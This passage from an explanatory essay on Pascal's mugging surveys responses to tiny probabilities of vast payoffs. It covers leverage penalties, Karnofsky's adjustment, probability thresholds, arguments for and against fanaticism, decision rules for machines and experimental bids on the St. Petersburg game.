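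Yudkowsky also found that the Muggle might act more sensibly than he talks. Suppose the mugger promises to save 3^^^3 lives, you give him a prior of 1 in 3^^^3, and then the sky opens. If that sight is a billion times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying, your credence rises to a billion in 3^^^3. This is still practically zero, but multiplying it by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved, so you hand over the five dollars. You would do the same if he had promised 3^^^^3 lives, since your response depends only on how good his evidence is. The behaviour is sensible, although you pay while remaining practically certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious", and it doesn't help the physicist, who wants to know whether her equations are true.

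If he saw a hole in the sky, he would pay up and reconsider the prior. If you have given something a probability of 10^-100 and then see evidence of 10^10 to one in its favour, you should suspect that you misjudged the prior, the evidence or both, rather than just move to 10^-90.

The mugger can reply that if anything a person could see would bring you to even odds, then by Bayes's theorem your credence in his story must already be high enough for that evidence to raise it that far. What a person sees in a century can multiply the odds by at most about 2^(3 × 10^15), so your credence today must be at least about one divided by that number. The number has around a quadrillion digits but is tiny compared with 3^^^3, so the mugger concludes that you should pay him now, before you see any such evidence.

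Yudkowsky refused to pay on the basis of evidence he had only imagined, and admitted that this was logically incoherent. He thought the incoherence was acceptable in a reasoner with limited computing power, who can't know everything that his own assumptions imply. I think he is right about people, but this defense doesn't cover an ideal Bayesian agent with unbounded utility. If anything such an agent could see within a century would convince it, it should pay today. An agent with bounded utility can refuse to pay even if it admits that it might be convinced.

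The leverage penalty faces two more objections. It counts people, so a threat to torture one person for 3^^^3 years avoids the penalty unless it also counts years or moments of experience. It also seems to derive beliefs about the world from a wish to avoid awkward decisions, when beliefs are supposed to match the world whether or not the results are convenient. Hanson's counting argument partly answers the second objection, since it gives a reason for the penalty that has nothing to do with muggers. A defender can also compare the penalty to Occam's razor. We can't use experience to justify our preference for simple hypotheses without already assuming it, and we keep it because we couldn't learn anything otherwise. Perhaps a leverage penalty is a similar assumption that we need in order to decide anything.

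### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used a much more ordinary starting point to argue for disbelieving big promises. People kept sending him rough calculations in which some speculative project did vastly more good per dollar than anything GiveWell recommended. His reply, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), starts from restaurant reviews.

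Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate accounted for the number of reviews by treating each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. With the same adjustment, the restaurant with three reviews falls to about 3.97, while the one with 200 falls only to about 4.70. The three reviews, though unbiased, are too few to outweigh what we already know about restaurants in general.

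Karnofsky treated the value of an action in the same way. Suppose experience tells you that the values of your actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone now estimates that a particular action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well. Bayes's rule tells you to average the two figures, weighting each by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/X², so the adjusted value is

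(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (1 + X²).

An estimate of 1 falls to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to 0.099, and an estimate of 100 to 0.01. Above an estimate of 1, the mugger's promise is worth less as it gets larger. Karnofsky said this matched his intuition that a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm a hundred, and that a threat to harm a hundred should carry more than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

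Karnofsky was answering people who say that even if a calculation is 99.99% likely to be worthless, the remaining 0.01% chance is enough when the stakes are high. They would value the action at 0.0001 × X. At X = 100 this gives 0.01, about the same as his formula gives. At X = 1,000 they would value it at 0.1, while he would value it at 0.001. They hold the chance of being right fixed as the claim grows, which is what Bostrom's mugger persuaded Pascal to do.

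The table compares these rules. The units differ from row to row, so only the trend along each row matters.

| How belief responds to a promise of U | Value at U = 10 | Value at U = 100 | Value at U = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence fixed at one in a million | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Leverage penalty (credence 1/U) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4^-N prior (credence 1/U²) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Karnofsky's adjustment | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

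Karnofsky's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error had stayed at 1, the adjusted value would have been X/2, which grows without limit. Assuming that the error grows is reasonable for muggers, who have no evidence, but a careful scientist with a surprising result deserves more credit. The second assumption is the bell curve, which has extremely thin tails. Under Karnofsky's prior, the probability that an action is worth 100 or more is smaller than one in 10^2,000. Yet some actions, such as developing a vaccine, do thousands of times more good than most things people do. He noted that one can apply the method to the logarithm of an action's value, which leaves more room for such cases, but someone still has to choose the curve and its width. BeerAdvocate had no formal justification for adding ten reviews rather than a hundred,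 and Karnofsky believed that its rankings had changed dramatically when it changed the number.

He said that he trusted his intuitions more than this framework, and that he would probably keep objecting to such calculations even if the framework turned out to be flawed. So the formula is better evidence that refusing can be reasonable than of how people think when they refuse.

### Ignoring small chances

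Perhaps people don't adjust their credences at all, but simply ignore chances that are small enough, whatever is at stake. The French naturalist Buffon proposed this in the eighteenth century. He observed that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within the day, which is about one in 10,000, and concluded that we can treat anything less probable as impossible. In the St. Petersburg game, only the first 13 branches have chances above one in 10,000. Each branch adds 50 cents to the game's expected value, so Buffon's rule makes the game worth $6.50. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a far lower threshold, of about one in two quadrillion. That keeps 50 branches and makes the game worth $25, which happens to be the most that Hacking thought many of us would pay.

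Kaj Sotala, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), tried to explain where a threshold might come from. We usually justify expected value by repetition. A 10% chance of a dollar is worth ten cents because you can expect ten such bets to earn about a dollar in total. Now suppose someone offers to create 10^100 happy lives, and you think the chance that he will do it is 10^-21. If you could accept one such offer every second for 60 years, you would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that even one of them succeeded would be about two in a trillion. You would almost certainly never get the average result that is supposed to justify taking the bet.

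Sotala's first attempt at a rule was to multiply a deal's probability by the number of times you could make such a deal in your life, and to ignore the deal if the answer is below one. He gave an example with 1,000 units of time to spend:

- Action A takes 1 unit of time, pays off one time in three, and has an expected utility of 2. You could do it 1,000 times and expect about 333 payoffs, for a total of 2,000.
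- Action B takes 3 units, pays off one time in 100 trillion, and has an unimaginably large expected utility. You could do it 333 times and expect about three trillionths of a payoff, so you count it as zero.
- Action C takes 5 units, pays off one time in a hundred, and has an expected utility of 20. You could do it 200 times and expect two payoffs, for a total of 4,000.

C is the right choice, though an ordinary maximiser of expected utility would choose B. Sotala admitted that a cutoff of one expected payoff was probably too high, because people who followed it wouldn't wear seat belts. He suggested letting the cutoff depend on how cautious a person is, but didn't know how to set it and asked his readers for ideas.

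Christian Tarsney derived a probability threshold from stochastic dominance, so he didn't have to choose one. An option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), he compared saving one life for certain with a tiny probability, p, of saving astronomically many. The method depends on also counting everything else of value in the world, which you are very unsure about.

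As a rough calculation, suppose the middle half of your uncertainty about the rest of the world covers a range a billion lives wide. Adding one certain life raises your chance of reaching a typical level within that range by about one in two billion. The long shot raises your chance of reaching the midpoint by about p/2, because it makes a difference only if it succeeds and the world would otherwise have fallen short. If p is below about one in a billion, the certain life gives you the better chance of reaching the midpoint, so the long shot can't dominate, however large its prize. *Exceeding Expectations* puts the threshold at probably no more than 10^-9. Below the threshold, dominance permits you to refuse the long shot but doesn't require you to.

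### Testing a threshold of one in a million

If someone ignores every outcome with a probability below one in a million, her decisions will oddly depend on how she groups the outcomes. If she faces ten thousand separate dangers, each with a one in ten million chance of killing her, her total chance of dying is about one in a thousand, which most people would pay something to avoid. But each danger falls below her threshold, so if she considers them one at a time, she won't pay to avoid any of them. A commenter on Sotala's post made the same point about a bad diet that adds a one in a million chance of each of a million diseases. If you dismiss each disease as too unlikely to matter, you will keep the diet, even though your chance of getting at least one of them is about 63%, which is reason enough to change it.

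Now suppose she enters a free lottery that will give her one of ten million different prizes, all equally likely. Each prize has a probability of one in ten million, so she ignores them all, even though she is certain to win one. According to Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail*, a paper on thresholds for AI agents, the economist Kenneth Arrow rejected fixed cutoffs partly because of cases like this. Razdan reports that Nicholas Smith replied that the threshold can vary from one decision to another and must never be higher than the probability of the most likely outcome. In this lottery, the threshold can be at most one in ten million, so she would have to consider every prize.

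That condition is too weak. If the lottery instead gave her a half chance of winning nothing and a half chance of drawing one of the ten million tickets, the most likely outcome would have a probability of one half, so Smith's condition would permit a threshold of one in a million. Each ticket would have a probability of one in 20 million, so she would ignore all of them and treat the lottery as worthless, although she would have an even chance of winning a prize. Smith could tell her to pick a lower threshold for this lottery, but then she would need a way to tell which lotteries require one.

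The philosopher Petra Kosonen has studied a better version called tail discounting. You rank all the outcomes of an option from worst to best and ignore only the extremes at each end, up to a *combined* probability of one in a million. In the changed lottery, this removes about twenty of the best tickets and leaves the rest. With the ten thousand dangers, it removes the worst millionth of the possibilities, but the one in a thousand chance of dying is far larger and still counts. It also removes a mugger's promise, because that outcome is at the very top of the ranking and has a credence of only one in 10 quadrillion.

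Tail discounting handles many risks within one decision, but risks can also be spread over many decisions. If our cautious person meets her ten thousand dangers on ten thousand different days, she ignores every one, because each day's danger falls in the tail. A defender can tell her to rank whole policies for living instead. One of Sotala's commenters argued similarly that heeding small everyday risks makes you better off over a lifetime, whereas paying muggers almost certainly never will. He thought there was a real threshold, the one that gives you the best median outcome, meaning the middle of the range of ways your life could go. But one lifetime isn't obviously the right unit. Sotala noticed that a gamble could be bad for you and good for your genes, since others who carry them would take similar gambles and some would win. The threshold is lower if the unit is a species, or every copy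 of a machine.

Sotala's first rule also changes its result abruptly near the cutoff. Suppose your life lasts 80 years. Under the rule, you should ignore an almost infinitely bad event that happens on average once every 80.01 years, but devote your life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. One defender replied that nobody knows how long they will live, so concern should fade gradually as the event gets rarer. Another commenter had considered a similar way of smoothing the cutoff and realized that it wouldn't help when the stakes are large enough. Even a small fraction of an almost infinite concern outweighs everything else, so the sudden jump remains and only moves, perhaps from once in 80 years to once in 8,000. He feared that only something like bounded utility would remove the jump.

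Ignoring chances below some threshold protects people from muggers who offer tiny chances of vast gains, but it can also expose them to swindlers whose bets carry a tiny chance of a large loss. A commenter proposed an "Inverse Lottery" in which 10,000 people each receive a dollar, except for one randomly chosen loser, who pays $20,000. Someone who ignores one-in-10,000 chances sees a free dollar and will keep taking tickets, although each one costs about a dollar on average. The organiser makes $10,001 a round.

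### What to put into a machine

A designer who accepts one of these accounts of human refusal can leave the machine's utility unbounded and change how it assigns probabilities. Yudkowsky's best idea was to give it a prior with the leverage penalty and the penalty for long programs, and to have it reconsider that prior if it ever saw strong evidence for something it had given an absurdly low probability. He conceded that the second part was "formally a tad underspecified", and he eventually described the problem as wide open. The difficulty with the dark energy equations matters more for a machine that does science than for a person in an alley. A designer who preferred Karnofsky's approach would need to supply the experience from which the machine forms its prior, and decide how low a probability it should give to very large effects.

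Thresholds are easier to program, and Razdan proposes one called "epsilon-screening", in which the machine discards any outcome with a probability below some small number, epsilon, before it calculates expected utility. Epsilon should be at least the probability that the machine's own reasoning or perception has failed badly, which engineers could estimate from the failure rates of its parts. He suggests that this probability might be one in 10 billion or less for a well-designed system. If a hypothesis is less probable than a malfunction, he argues, a malfunction better explains any evidence that seems to support it, so the machine will never have reason to believe it.

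This gives a principled starting point for the threshold, but the argument is too strong. If you flip a coin 40 times and write down the results, that exact sequence had a prior probability of about one in a trillion, far less than one in 10 billion, yet you are right to believe it occurred. A malfunction might have produced that sequence, but it could as easily have produced any of a trillion others, so the coin having landed that way is a much better explanation. Evidence can therefore raise a hypothesis from below the threshold to near certainty. A machine could safely ignore improbable hypotheses when choosing what to do only if it still kept track of their probabilities as evidence came in.

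Razdan also suggests that a group of machines could use a lower threshold than any one of them, because a majority is much less likely to fail at the same time than a single machine is to fail. That holds if their failures are independent, which would be a poor assumption for copies of the same program, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

A related proposal is for machines that are unsure which moral theory is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), an imaginary robot gives 1% credence to a theory that rates one action at −10,000 and another at −1,000. If the robot averages the ratings of all its theories, weighted by credence, that theory contributes 0.01 × 9,000 = 90 units in favour of the second action. The other theories, which share the remaining 99% of its credence, would have to prefer the first action by about 91 units on average to outweigh it.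 One remedy is to trim the most extreme ratings at each end before averaging, much as Kosonen's rule trims outcomes. But a theory with slightly more credence than the trimmed share can still dominate if its numbers are large enough. Using the median rating instead removes the problem, but a machine that applied the median to outcomes rather than to moral theories would ignore a 49% chance of catastrophe.

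Any threshold also has to suit the number of decisions the machine makes. A machine that ignored every one in ten million chance of killing someone, and took such a chance a billion times a year, would kill about a hundred people a year. Razdan answers that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than a malfunction, and that engineers should examine severe, improbable ones separately, with different thresholds. A lower threshold would also reduce these deaths, but the machine would then take more muggers seriously. If its utility is unbounded and it gives a mugger's promise a probability even slightly above the threshold, he can outweigh everything else by naming a large enough number. Razdan criticises bounded utility as ad hoc but recommends it as an optional second safeguard.

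## The case that the refusal is a mistake

The leverage penalty, Karnofsky's adjustment and the thresholds all assume that people are right to turn the mugger down. Some philosophers think refusing such gambles can be a mistake. On their view, an ideal agent would accept some bets that nearly everyone finds crazy, and people who refuse them have failed to grasp the numbers.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, describes a donor with $2,000. She can give it to a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers could run blissful minds indefinitely. The chance that her donation makes this happen might be one in 10^100. Wilkinson finds it counterintuitive to choose the research,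 but he defends a view on which it is better, even if the $2,000 would otherwise save a billion people.

A fanatic can still turn down Pascal's mugger by disputing his probabilities. The question here is what she should do once the probabilities are settled.

### The millionth life

The case for fanaticism usually starts from the idea that value is linear in lives. The millionth person rescued from a flood has as much to lose as the first, however many others are already safe. If each life counts equally, saving a million lives is worth exactly a million times as much as saving one, and the same reasoning holds for any number of lives. Under the bounded function from earlier, U(n) = n/(n + 10^10), however, saving one more person once a trillion are safe is worth only about a ten-thousandth as much as saving the first.

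Utilitarians accept linear value, but other moral views can also lack an upper limit on value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) observe in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that giving extra weight to the badly off or to equality doesn't automatically create one. They find a lower limit even harder to believe in, because another year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad when there have already been many.

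Shulman's bounded preference for living forever over living 10,000 years was about his own life. A person can care less and less about extra years for herself without thinking that other people's lives matter less as their number grows. Wilkinson spreads the prize in his example over many separate lives to keep the two issues separate.

In the discussion of Freeman's post, endoself, the user who thought he valued each person equally, replied that Freeman had shown only that the most obvious way of handling unbounded utility fails. No known decision theory fit the best description endoself had of his own preferences, and he took this as a reason to look for a better theory. Meanwhile, he was working on a mathematical problem that he hoped would help someone build a superintelligence with good goals, since it would understand the difficulties with unbounded utility far better than he did. He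 thought this was much more likely to lead to an enormous good than trying to please improbable gods, so he had no trouble with Freeman's apple.

Linear value doesn't lead to fanaticism by itself. You could agree that a million lives are worth a million times one life and still dislike gambling with them. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory lets people give extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. Someone might, for instance, square the probability of winning, so that a one in a million chance counts as one in a trillion. But they would still choose the gamble over a sure thing if the prize were more than a trillion times as good. As Beckstead and Thomas note, this kind of risk aversion doesn't rule out fanaticism unless utility also has a ceiling.

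### Large numbers and small chances

Fanatics need to explain why almost everyone disagrees with them. One explanation is *scope insensitivity*, the tendency to value a good about the same no matter how many people it benefits. Beckstead and Thomas cite research by the psychologists Baron and Greene on how people value public goods as an example of how badly untutored intuition handles large numbers of people. Someone with this tendency feels much the same about saving a billion people as about saving 10^80, so they see no reason to accept worse odds for the larger number.

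Wilkinson adds evidence that people are also insensitive to probability. Jurors are equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match is one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in a million. If the police tested a million innocent people, a one-in-100 chance of a false match would wrongly implicate about 10,000 of them, and a one-in-a-million chance about one. In another study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In a third, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

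The jurors might be taking the rarer error too seriously or the more common one too lightly. A person who made the first mistake, treating one in 10 quadrillion like one in 100, would be more inclined to pay the mugger. The patients and the uninsured fit Wilkinson's purpose better, because they ignored a small chance altogether. But their mistake is easy to show, because anyone who takes a hundred separate 1 per cent risks will probably come to harm at least once. A person could ignore one-in-10-quadrillion chances every day of her life and almost certainly never regret it.

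### Trades with the devil

Fanatics can also argue without appealing to psychology, by reaching their conclusion through steps that each look reasonable. Beckstead and Thomas imagine you on your deathbed, with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times as large and cuts its probability by 0.1 per cent, which multiplies your expected years by 9.99.

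The chance that your ticket works is around one in ten billion after about 23,000 trades, and less than one in 10^21 after 50,000. By then the ticket would give you 10^50,000 years of life if it worked, but you will almost certainly die that night.

Doubting the devil won't help, as it helped with the mugger, because the example stipulates the odds. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles must do at least one of the following:

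- Accept fanaticism, which they call "recklessness".
- Accept timidity. At some point, you turn down a trade that costs only a sliver of probability, and would do so however large the new prize was.
- Give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

How far you go with the devil depends on how you value the years and the odds.

| How you value the tickets | Trades you accept | The ticket you keep |
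|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility, n/(n + 10^10) for n years | 13 | 98.7% chance of 10 trillion years |
| Every year counts equally, but you ignore chances below one in a million | 13,808 | about a one in a million chance of 10^13,808 years |
| Every year counts equally | all 50,000 | less than a one in 10^21 chance of 10^50,000 years |

The threshold works surprisingly badly. It stops you from making the last 36,000 trades, but by then you have exchanged a guaranteed year of life for a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of success. With a lower threshold, you would accept even more of the devil's trades.

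Yudkowsky's Lifespan Dilemma, a 2009 thought experiment based on an argument by Wei Dai, uses the same kind of sequence with much larger prizes. *Lifespan Dilemma*, a LessWrong wiki entry by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, describes it as a counterintuitive consequence of maximising expected utility with an unbounded utility function. You start with an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and otherwise die within the hour. For a penny, a salesman will raise your lifespan from N years to 10^N, but reduce your chance of getting it by one part in a million. Further upgrades are free. After about 2.3 billion of them, your chance of surviving the hour is one in 10^1000.

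Caring less about each additional year doesn't by itself give you a reason to stop trading. Suppose you value only the logarithm of your lifespan, so that each tenfold increase is worth the same to you. The first trade still takes you from 10 billion units of value to 10^(10 billion). You have a reason to stop only if the value of extra years falls off much faster than that, so that the total value approaches a ceiling.

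The usual objection to giving up transitivity is that someone can exploit your preferences to take your money. If you prefer each ticket to the one before but the first to the last, then when you complain, the salesman can offer to sell you back your original ticket for another penny, and you will gladly pay. You then have the ticket you started with and two cents less, and he can repeat the process until you run out of pennies. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside the option of giving up transitivity, though they think it fair to become somewhat more confident in it after seeing what is wrong with the others.

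### The price of stopping

A timid person can say that her first 10 trillion years are so valuable that even a 0.1 per cent risk to them is serious. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case in which the good at risk was unlikely to begin with. A raffle gives you a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid theory might imply that this is at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of people, however large.

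The raffle can be changed in stages. In the first stage, a winning ticket saves 10,000 people, but one time in a hundred the mechanism fails and only 999 are saved. That seems much better than the original. In the second stage, a winning ticket saves 100,000, or 998 if the mechanism fails. Each stage multiplies the likely number saved by ten, and saves one fewer person in an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand. After a thousand stages, nobody is saved if the mechanism fails, and the ticket has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 people. If every stage was an improvement, this must be better than the original raffle, so the timid theory implies that one of the stages was not an improvement.

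Bounded value can also make a person strangely cautious about ordinary coin tosses. Suppose 10 billion happy years would bring your life very close to the ceiling. You can have either of these gambles:

- Heads gives you 10^10 happy years, and tails gives you an hour of misery.
- Heads gives you 10^80 happy years, and tails gives you an hour and one second of misery.

The extra 70 zeros are worth almost nothing to you, so the extra second can outweigh them, and you take the first gamble. A higher ceiling would change your choice, but the same problem would arise again with longer lives.

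Timidity doesn't reliably keep people away from long shots either, so an agent that adopts bounded utility to avoid being ruled by far-fetched stories could still end up planning around one. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too, though they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the world's total value is bounded and the official history is true, the world is already near the ceiling, and benefiting everyone alive adds practically nothing. It might then be better to choose a policy that benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, over one that benefits everyone alive if the official history is true.

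### Egypt, the Indus Valley and distant galaxies

The utopians' decision depends on history they can't change. Wilkinson and Beckstead and Thomas think all timid theories have some version of this problem, and they use it to argue for fanaticism. It seems obvious that you shouldn't need to study ancient Egypt, or a galaxy you can never reach, to decide which of two projects will do more good today.

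Suppose project X has a 50 per cent chance of creating 10^20 happy lives, and project Y has a 0.05 per cent chance of creating 10^14. X is a thousand times as likely to work and would create a million times as many lives. But there may also be 10^14 happy people in a galaxy beyond our reach, and the same physics that would let X succeed would have let those people exist. The table shows the total number of happy lives in each case.

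| | X would succeed and the galaxy is full (50%) | Y would succeed and the galaxy is empty (0.05%) | Neither would succeed and the galaxy is empty (49.95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose X | 10^20 + 10^14 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose Y | 10^14 | 10^14 | 0 |

If we apply the bounded function U(n) = n/(n + 10^10) to these totals, X has an expected utility of just under 0.5 and Y has about 0.50045, so the agent chooses Y. In effect, it is guarding against an empty universe, since X succeeds only where there are already plenty of happy people. That reason is coherent, but it would no longer apply if the agent knew the galaxy was empty, even though neither project affects the galaxy.

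Wilkinson's Indology argument starts from our ignorance of the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that some long shot is no better than a safe alternative. If you think things in the Indus Valley could have gone anywhere from very well to very badly, and the range is wide enough, adding that uncertain value to both options can give the long shot a better chance of reaching every level of total value, which makes the long shot preferable. Tarsney's argument from stochastic dominance used the same effect.

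But if archaeologists found out exactly what happened there, any finding would add the same fixed amount to both options, which shouldn't change their order. You would then conclude that the long shot is no better after all, and you know this before anybody starts digging. Wilkinson thinks that waiting for the research, or ignoring what you know it would lead you to think, is more absurd than accepting fanaticism.

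Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principles behind both arguments can also be used against fanaticism. The argument from distant galaxies relies on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options never changes which is better. To see the problem, let W be a St. Petersburg game that pays in happy lives, with a half chance of 2, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on. Games X and Y both depend on the same extra coin toss. X pays 1 life on heads and one less than twice W's result on tails. Y does the same with heads and tails reversed.

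X therefore has a half chance of giving 1 life, a quarter chance of 3 and an eighth chance of 7. W has the same odds, but each of its prizes is one life larger, so W is better than X. W is better than Y for the same reason. By separability, W here together with a copy of W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here together with Y there. But one of X and Y always gives 1 life, and the other always gives one less than twice W's prize. Together they give twice W's prize, the same as W and its copy, so the pair of Ws would have to be better than itself.

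If separability covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, the contradiction disappears and the argument for fanaticism works again. Russell asks what could justify the principle for those gambles without equally justifying it for all gambles. He also shows that someone with bounded values can keep the unrestricted principle by placing separate ceilings on the value of what happens nearby and what happens far away. Such an agent would choose project X whatever the distant galaxy contained. But once the value of that galaxy was close to its ceiling, no improvement there could make up for a large loss nearby.

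The Indology argument has a similar flaw. It assumes that if nothing you could learn would make one option better than another, it isn't better now. Fanatics break this rule themselves, because they must value some games like the St. Petersburg game above every prize those games can pay. Suppose two such games are played independently, and the second pays slightly more at every stage. The second is clearly better. But once a fanatic sees which finite prize it paid, they would rather have an unplayed ticket for the first, whatever that prize was.

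Russell again restores an argument for fanaticism by weakening the rule and adding other assumptions, but its conclusion is only that we must be fanatics about good outcomes or about bad ones. He concludes that every consistent position is very strange and says he doesn't know which is true. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that the original argument from separability fails but maintains that a more careful version is compelling.

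### Where fanaticism leads

Fanaticism about finite prizes leads back to Pascal's original wager. If a one in a trillion chance of some finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is correct in being nearly certain that it can't create anything of infinite value. It could use its resources to build a utopia, but if its members are fanatics, they will probably use nearly all of them looking for a way to create infinite value, even as they grow ever more certain that there isn't one.

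There is also an argument that even people who believe value is bounded should behave like fanatics. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that value has a ceiling and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the view that every life counts equally. If she handles uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility, and always accepts a preference that one view supports and the other doesn't oppose, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that her overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities the two views assign. That sum has no ceiling, however little weight the second view gets. Beckstead and Thomas say that one could reasonably take this as an objection to handling moral uncertainty that way. A designer who wanted a machine's utility to stay bounded would have to make sure it didn't reason like this.

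### When an intuition is evidence

If an argument is valid, you can either accept its conclusion or reject a premise. Dai meant the argument behind the Lifespan Dilemma as a case against unbounded utility, because it implied that you should trade an 80 per cent chance of a very long life for a minuscule chance of a longer one. Wilkinson acknowledges that Bostrom, Beckstead and the philosopher Amanda Askell have all used fanatical verdicts to discredit theories that imply them. If you are surer that the donor should save a billion people from malaria than that the value of lives has no ceiling, you can reasonably reject the claim about value.

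Fanatics reply that a biased intuition shouldn't count as evidence. But for this reply to work, people's bias about small probabilities must explain the refusal without also discrediting the intuitions that support fanaticism, and Wilkinson's evidence discredits one of them. Each of the devil's trades adds a small risk of losing everything. People who see no difference between a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm and no risk at all will naturally think that a 0.1 per cent cut in their chances hardly matters, so their intuition that every trade is worth making is suspect too.

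Linear value is less vulnerable to this objection. You can see that the millionth person matters as much as the first without picturing a million people, because you can think about her on her own. The judgement that the devil's last ticket is a terrible deal is harder to assess. Anybody can understand that you will almost certainly die tonight, but nobody can picture what 10^50,000 years would be worth, so scope insensitivity might still explain why the prize seems too small.

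One sign of a bias is that its effect weakens when people notice it. Yudkowsky knew about scope insensitivity and thought it resolved other famous puzzles about large numbers. Yet he wrote that the Lifespan Dilemma confused him, and that his intuitions got stranger the more he questioned them. He is only one person, but it is hard to explain his reaction by saying he had never thought about large numbers.

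A LessWrong commenter compared the problem to judging distances. Instinct and practice are enough to hit a dartboard, but nobody can estimate the distance to the Moon by eye, so we calculate it. He added that for deciding what to do next, human judgement is still much better than any formal method we have. We can also check the Moon calculation by sending a spacecraft, whereas we have no independent way to check a calculation that favoured letting a billion people die for a one in 10^100 chance of something better.

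Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the intuition behind the refusal may come from worries that the thought experiments are meant to exclude. In real life, a person who thinks she has found a tiny chance of an enormous gain should worry that someone is tricking her, that her evidence is bad or that she is hallucinating. If people carry these worries into the thought experiments, their refusal would be sensible as a response to real offers, but it would be poor evidence about what an agent should do when it knows the odds.

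## What people do when offered tiny chances of vast rewards

Nobody can properly test premise 1, the claim that people do not act on unlikely gods, because no experimenter can offer a godlike reward. Freeman's post came closest to a test. He had wondered whether Pascal's mugging had ever earned anyone money, so he gave his readers a payment address and promised to update the post with the total. As of 7 June 2011, nobody had sent him anything.

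One reader said his girlfriend agreed to send a dollar after he explained the offer, but he had locked himself out of his payment account and couldn't pass it on. She agreed because she thought she was better off without the soda she would otherwise have bought, not because Freeman might be a god. Another reader said he would have paid, except that a charity researching artificial intelligence was many orders of magnitude more likely than Freeman to be a god.

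Freeman's total of zero is weak evidence for the premise. He had told his readers that the offer was false, promised not to spend the money on anything they would find valuable, and recommended a better charity. And as Shulman argued, someone who takes tiny chances of vast rewards seriously has better places to send a dollar, so Freeman might not hear from such people even if they exist.

Surveys that put an offer like the mugger's to ordinary people are hard to find, though some may exist. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post about everyday responses to remote risks, suggested that people may have developed a defence against con men that makes them reject any promise of huge expected value based on a shaky probability. He had once planned to study this but abandoned the idea. A useful survey would also have to ask how likely people think it is that the mugger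 is telling the truth, because a refusal might otherwise show only that they think he is lying.

There is much more evidence about gambles with known odds and smaller prizes.

### Bids for the St. Petersburg game

Most people offer far less for the St. Petersburg game than Hacking's $25. In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Hayden and Platt (2009) gave 20 Duke University students $5 or $10 a week before taking real bids for the game, so that the money would feel like their own. The median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people, mostly readers of a New York Times article who had volunteered for surveys, said what they would pay to play. Their median answer was $1.50, although one person said $50,000.

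The smallest prize in this game is $1, so nobody can lose by paying a dollar to play. Yet 40 of the 220 people offered less than that, and another 68 offered exactly $1. So nearly half would pay nothing for the chance of winning more than the minimum. That chance is one in two, so neglect of remote possibilities can't explain their offers. Some people probably dislike gambling or suspect a trick, and a few said so in their comments.

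Hayden and Platt also asked about versions of the game that stop after a fixed number of tosses. A version with a top prize of $8 is worth $2.50 on average, and one with a top prize of $32,768 is worth $8.50. The median bid for each version was $1.50 or $2, and bids did not differ reliably between versions. Doubts about whether the house could pay can't explain such low bids when the top prize is $8.

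People offered more per game when they could play many times. This makes sense, because a single game will probably pay $1 or $2, while in 1,000 games there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one pays $512 or more. Hayden and Platt suggest that people value the game at roughly its median payoff, which is between $1 and $2 for a single game and rises when the game is repeated. One of Sotala's commenters had recommended something similar as a policy for life. Hayden and Platt don't claim that people use the median for every gamble, and they accept that other explanations might fit their results.

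Ignorance of the mathematics doesn't seem to explain the bids. Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, collected hypothetical bids from students and from specialists in statistics, economics and management science. Both groups bid as if they had worked out that a game lasts two tosses on average, then offered what it pays if it ends on the second toss.

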